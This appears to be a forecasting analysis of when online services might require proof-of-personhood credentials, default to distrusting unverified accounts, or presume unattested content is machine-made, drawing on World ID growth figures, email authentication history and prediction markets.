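People seem to become suspicious when human and AI content are mixed. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in the same eye-tracking study, people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling them that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing profiles of both kinds. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that Amazon's bookshop is this kind of environment, because readers can suspect any title and have no reliable way to check it.

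People don't suspect all unlabelled work equally, either. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who saw pictures without labels tended to attribute the ones they liked to humans, whatever their real source. A seal may therefore help a weak human artist more than a strong one, while a skilled user of AI can benefit from leaving work unlabelled.

Creators who use AI have good reason not to disclose it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled "AI-generated" instead of "human-created". If a human-made label raises the value of a work, people who use AI also have a reason to claim the label falsely.

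Few experiments test how a seal on some human work affects people's view of the rest. The closest evidence comes from part of Pennycook's second experiment, which put a "verified" label on some true headlines as well as warnings on some false ones. People then considered sharing about 27% of the unlabelled false headlines, compared with 36% when there were only warnings and 30% when there were no labels. Once they had seen that true headlines could carry a label, they were less inclined to assume that unlabelled ones were true. Human-authorship seals might work the same way if readers saw them often. At present, someone browsing a bookshop may never see one, and so has no reason to wonder why a particular book lacks it.

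## What does the record imply for the odds and dates of a default change?

At least one large service will probably require a personhood credential for a risky action, such as buying scarce tickets, by 2035 and perhaps by 2030. There is about an even chance that by 2035 several of the largest social platforms will distrust unverified accounts by default. Platforms and search engines probably won't presume that unattested content comes from a machine by then.

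### Three outcomes that anyone could check

- **Credential requirement:** a service with at least 100 million users refuses one kind of action, in at least one country, to anyone without a personhood credential.
- **Platform default:** at least two of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X restrict or demote ordinary accounts whose holders haven't shown that they are real people. The two must have different owners, or Meta could settle the question alone, and the default must apply in at least one country of 50 million people or more.
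- **Content presumption:** at least two large platforms or search engines label, demote or exclude items as machine-made purely because they carry no attestation or provenance metadata.

If a national identity number counted as a personhood credential, Indian Railways would have met the credential requirement in July 2025. World ID for Zoom doesn't meet the requirement because employers, not Zoom, impose the check. World ID has three levels, which Axios lists as a selfie, a government document and an Orb scan, and each company chooses which to accept. A selfie would count only if it limited how many accounts one person could open.

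The most likely candidates are services where one fake person can do a lot of damage. DocuSign is testing World ID to confirm that a real person is behind a signature. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has also launched tools to help banks fight fraud.

Paid badges and age checks don't count toward the platform default, because they aren't meant to show that a real person runs the account. X and Facebook have each taken partial steps toward such a default. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when X's systems flag an account as a possible bot, X asks the user for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID. Accounts that aren't flagged don't get the request.

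Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) describes a free, optional badge for adults who record a short video selfie, which Meta compares with their existing profile photos. Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, point out that the user supplies both the video and the photos, and that Meta states no limit on how many accounts one face can verify. If Meta began to demote everyone without the badge, that would count towards the platform default no matter how weak the check is.

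Instagram will limit recommendations for AI-generated influencer profiles that don't disclose what they are, according to *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026). The content presumption would also penalise a human photographer whose picture is unsigned.

### The coverage each outcome needs

Requiring a credential can make sense for a seller even at very low coverage. Suppose touts make half of the attempts to buy scarce tickets, a tenth of their attempts carry borrowed credentials, and turning away an honest fan costs the seller as much as serving a tout. The threshold formula then gives a minimum coverage of 10%. If turning away a fan costs 10% less than serving a tout, the minimum falls to zero.

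The platform default requires much higher coverage. In the first worked example, which assumed that 45% of items were abusive, demoting unauthenticated items became worthwhile at 67% coverage. If only 10% of a platform's accounts are abusive and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold rises to about 96%.

For the content presumption, suppose a platform wants to be right nine times out of ten when it labels an unattested item machine-made. If *m* is the share of all items that are machine-made, and none of those carries a false attestation, the share of human work that must carry one is

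`c = 1 − m / [9(1 − m)]`

When half of all items are machine-made, attestations must cover 89% of human-made items for the presumption to be accurate enough. That requirement falls to 67% when three-quarters are machine-made and to zero when nine-tenths are. Growth in machine-made content could therefore make the presumption accurate enough even if nobody adopted attestations. But the platform would then mislabel every human-made item it carried, so accuracy alone might not persuade it to change the default.

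### How long voluntary growth would take

World had 9,678,662 verified people at the end of 2024, according to Biometric Update's *World caps landmark year as it aims to define 'human'*, and about 18 million roughly sixteen months later. That gives a monthly growth rate and a doubling time of

`ln(18 / 9.68) / 16 = 0.0388`

`ln 2 / 0.0388 = 17.9 months`

Three billion holders would be half of all internet users. Growing from 18 million to three billion takes 7.4 doublings, or about eleven years, so World would reach that number in 2037 if the pace held.

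It has not held so far. The first row below starts from 1.8 million sign-ups, a figure quoted in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many people will have signed up for World ID* (2023) that may include people who hadn't visited an Orb.

| Period | People at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to July 2024 | 1.8 million to 6 million | 7–8 months |
| July to December 2024 | 6 million to 9.7 million | about 8 months |
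| December 2024 to January 2026 | 9.7 million to over 17 million | about 16 months |
| January to April 2026 | over 17 million to 17.9 million | at least 35 months |

If World doubled in size every 35 months, it would reach three billion people in about 2047. If it instead kept adding about 530,000 people a month, its average since the end of 2024, it would need around 470 years.

Growth also slows as a system runs out of willing people. If World's growth starts at the 17.9-month doubling pace and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would cover half of internet users in late 2038 and 96% in 2045.

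World is trying to make enrolment easier. It has offered its identity app in more than 150 countries since October 2026, but EconoTimes notes that its "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb. World planned to put enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles for most residents to be within five or ten minutes of one. Those Orbs would help a local ticket seller but would hardly change the worldwide figure.

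### Faster ways to issue credentials

A social platform can prompt its users to verify without sending them elsewhere. Suppose Meta prompts every unverified Facebook user once a month, and 5% of them complete the selfie check each time. Coverage after *n* months is `1 − 0.95^n`, which passes 67% after 22 months and 96% after 63. These dates assume everyone is equally willing, but people who ignored the first twenty prompts are less likely to accept the next one, so the later gains in coverage would take longer.

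Phone makers could be almost as fast. If people replace their phones every four years, and every new phone creates a credential during setup, coverage reaches 67% in about two years and eight months and 96% in just under four years. A software update could reach those levels sooner, though the maker would still need to check a passport or something similar to limit each person to one credential.

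A government can register people quickly, but they may not use the digital version of their ID. Liang (2026), in *Indonesia's IKD digital ID passes 20.5M users*, reports that 208 million Indonesians have registered for electronic ID, while the digital identity programme has 20.5 million users, about a tenth as many. That is still more than World has verified worldwide.

The table compares these speeds with the thresholds. The entries for mandates assume that a government or phone maker imposes a requirement, and the times in them start from the day it takes effect.

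| Outcome | Coverage now | Coverage needed | Voluntary growth | Mandate or default issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential requirement | World: 0.3% of internet users | 0–10% | No wait if the threshold is zero; for 10%, until late 2033 at World's average pace | Months, if people already hold a suitable ID |
| Platform default | No published figure for Facebook's badge | 67–96% | Two to five years with steady prompts; until the 2040s if it relies on World | Three to four years through new phones |
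| Content presumption, photos | Unknown, probably a few percent at most | 89% if half of images are machine-made | Decades, if it depends on professional cameras | About three and a half years through new phones |
| Content presumption, books | Below 1% of new US titles | 89% if half of titles are machine-made | Registrations would have to rise more than 200-fold | No such mandate in prospect |

From January 2028, California will require capture devices to include provenance data by default. If phone makers apply the rule worldwide, coverage of new photos could reach 89% in mid-2031. But if uploading and editing destroyed a fifth of the signatures, coverage could never pass 80%. The rule also wouldn't add provenance data to the billions of photos people took before 2028.

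### Email's timetable as a base rate

Industry work on email authentication began in about 2004, and the bulk-sender rules took effect about twenty years later, in February 2024. Google had announced its rule only four months earlier. Stricter enforcement began in November 2025, 21 months after the rules took effect.

World and the first consumer camera with built-in signing both launched in 2023. On email's timetable, the first broad mandate for each technology would come in about 2043, and strict enforcement in about 2045.

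Email authentication took most of the twenty years to spread, but the providers' decision to require it took effect within months. Microsoft gave bulk senders 33 days between announcing its requirement and first refusing mail. Anyone who waits for a platform to announce a new default may have very little time to prepare.

We can also estimate the odds by pooling the four protocols in this record. Email authentication went about 20 years before a default change, and web encryption went 18 years, counting to Chrome's "Not secure" label. Caller ID authentication has gone 8 years without one, and DNSSEC has gone 21. That makes two default changes in 67 protocol-years, or about 3% a year. At a constant 3%, the chance of a change is 6% by the end of 2028, 11% by the end of 2030 and 24% by the end of 2035.

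Four cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably. All four also have finished standards and well-known histories, so the sample leaves out abandoned protocols, which would lower the rate. The rate wasn't constant either, since both changes came when the technology was at least 18 years old and coverage was already high. If systems as young as World ID or signed photos follow the same pattern, a 6% chance by 2028 is too high for them.

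Narrow changes came much sooner. PayPal and a few others were already using DMARC to protect their own names in 2012. The credential requirement is narrow in the same way, so we can infer little about it from the 3% rate.

### Where email is a poor guide

No company can prove personhood for billions of people the way a few large senders authenticated most of the mail. Proving personhood also exposes something private, whereas a DMARC record contains nothing more personal than an address for reports. World has already met legal resistance over privacy, while DKIM never did.

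On the other hand, most users already carry a camera and a fingerprint or face reader. Meta says its check typically takes a few minutes, while a large company may need months to find all its mail servers. One platform can also build the check, prompt its users and change the default without waiting for a standards body, whereas in email different organisations did those jobs.

AI puts more pressure on platforms than spam put on mailbox providers. Spam filters improved while authentication spread, so Gmail could wait to change its default. Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, predicting that platforms will get worse at identifying AI content as AI gets better at imitating reality. He thinks it will be more practical to "fingerprint real media", with camera makers signing images at capture. If he is right, more abuse will get past the filters, and platforms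 will need less coverage before they change their defaults.

However, the same AI tools can defeat a simple check. A fraudster who can generate a convincing profile can perhaps generate a matching selfie video. Stronger AI therefore increases the demand for proof but makes the easiest kind less useful.

The content presumption also depends on claims of human authorship, which are much harder to check than a DKIM signature or a person's face.

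### Estimates

The ranges below are this reference's own estimates of the chance that each outcome will have happened by the end of the year shown.

| Outcome | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | Assumption that moves the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential requirement | 20–40% | 40–60% | 65–85% | Whether services choose personhood credentials over ordinary identity checks |
| Platform default | 5–15% | 15–30% | 35–60% | Whether platforms can still find fake accounts without asking everyone for proof |
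| Content presumption | 1–3% | 3–8% | 10–25% | Whether most phones sign photos and platforms preserve the signatures |

Demand for some kind of check seems close to certain, but it's unclear which kind services will choose. A bank or ticket seller may find a passport scan easier to buy and to defend to a regulator. Suppose there is an even chance that large services come to prefer personhood credentials. The chance of a strict credential requirement by 2030 might be 75% if they do and 25% if they don't, which averages to 50%.

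The estimate for a change in the platform default starts from the 11% base rate for 2030. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that detection of fake accounts fails badly by then. A default change might follow in half of those cases and in a tenth of the others, which gives an overall chance of 20%. Someone who thinks detection is already failing should put the figure nearer 50%.

I estimate a 17% chance that the content presumption will hold in 2035. This assumes a 40% chance that most phones sign photos by default and most platforms preserve the signatures, with a 35% chance of the presumption if both happen and a 5% chance otherwise. Nearly all of the 17% is for photos and video. For text alone, I would put the chance below 3%.

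### What other forecasters have said

No published forecast covers any of these outcomes in quite this form. The closest for content is a RAND Forecasting Initiative question on whether the New York Times, CBC, or BBC would announce that they would publish only photos or videos with digital provenance by the end of May 2024. Forecasters gave this a 4% chance, and it didn't happen. It would have been an easier step than the content presumption, because a news organisation controls its own photographers.

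The same forecasters, at the RAND Forecasting Initiative, gave a 3% chance that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or Twitter would let users view provenance data during 2023 (*Will YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, or Twitter enable digital provenance*, 2023). They gave a 10% chance that a platform would label AI-written text. Neither happened by its deadline. They also correctly gave a 98% chance that World would have fewer than four million sign-ups by September 2023. Forecasts of slow adoption were right on these questions, but all of the questions had deadlines within about a year, and platforms have since begun to show some provenance data.

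Traders betting on World's growth have been more optimistic. On 18 May 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that World would show more than 30 million verified people by the end of the year at 28%, according to Orrery's *Over 30M humans verified on World Network by December 31?* (2026). To get there, World would have had to add about 1.4 million people a month from mid-April, four times its recent pace. But the market had only $827 available to trade, and buyers' and sellers' prices were 31 cents apart, so the 28% is hardly a reliable forecast. Struct lists an earlier market on whether World would reach 20 million by the end of 2025. It did not, since it had only 17.9 million in April 2026.

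Questions on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, are looser. In *Which social media platforms will implement proof-of-humanity measures before 2026?*, traders gave 37% each to Instagram, X and TikTok and 11% each to YouTube and Reddit, while Facebook had already resolved as yes. The question counted optional measures, so these odds are far too high to use for a platform default.

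Six traders on Manifold give a 96% chance that a major platform will ban or clearly label AI-generated content before the end of 2026. Such labels support treating unlabeled content as human-made, which is the opposite of the content presumption.

*How many of my predictions* lists seven things Doucet expected by the end of 2027 as AI-run accounts filled the internet, including a higher premium on "verified human" accounts. Traders expected about 4.5 of the seven to come true, with Doucet as the judge. A premium on verification can exist without penalties for unverified accounts, and Facebook's free badge arguably provides one already.

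### A faster course

The best case for an early platform default is Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires the largest services to let adults verify their identity and to offer them a filter that removes unverified users. On 10 July 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, named Facebook as one of these services and opened a consultation, *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026). MLex's *Major social media platforms face UK duties on content filters, user IDs* (2026) reports that Ofcom expects to finish the codes in 2027.

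The law firm Slaughter and May describes the aim as "offering choice, not mandating use", so a platform could comply and leave the filter off, but it would already have built a verification system and a working filter. If enough people verified, the platform could turn the filter on for everyone by changing one setting. With steady prompts from late 2027, coverage would reach 67% in the second half of 2029 by the 22-month calculation, early enough for a default change by 2030.

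A rival network could speed up a default change. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI has reportedly considered a social network that would use biometrics to keep bots out, perhaps with Apple's Face ID, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed a link with World. A new network can require proof from its first day because it has no users to lose. If people moved there to escape bots, Facebook and X would have a commercial reason to require proof too.

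A faster change for content would also require phone makers to apply California's 2028 rule everywhere and platforms to keep signatures intact through uploads. A shocking fake, such as a forged video that moved a market or an election, could then persuade platforms to start marking unsigned footage, beginning with news, much as Gmail began with bulk senders.

### A slower course

Platforms may never need a new default, because they can ask only suspicious accounts for proof, as X does. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake. Its software flags 90 of the fakes and 45 of the honest accounts (5%), and the platform asks only those 135 for a selfie. Asking everyone would reach ten more fakes and bother another 855 honest users. While detection works this well, a platform has little reason to challenge everyone, and Meta could go on offering its badge for years as a mark of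 extra trust.

The credentials could also fail before anyone requires them. Idena, a small network, paid its members for proving they were people, which gave them a reason to sell access to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 groups controlled at least 40% of the accounts. If something similar happened to World, a service that required World's credential would turn away honest users and get little protection in return. One serious leak of selfies or identity documents might also reduce demand for the credentials.

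Signed media has less time to recover from a failure because the first broad mandates are close. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* concludes that C2PA is unreliable for high-stakes uses. If forgers start producing fake photos with valid signatures soon after the camera rule takes effect in 2028, platforms may decide that a signature is weak evidence that a photo is real, and that a missing signature is even weaker evidence that it is fake.
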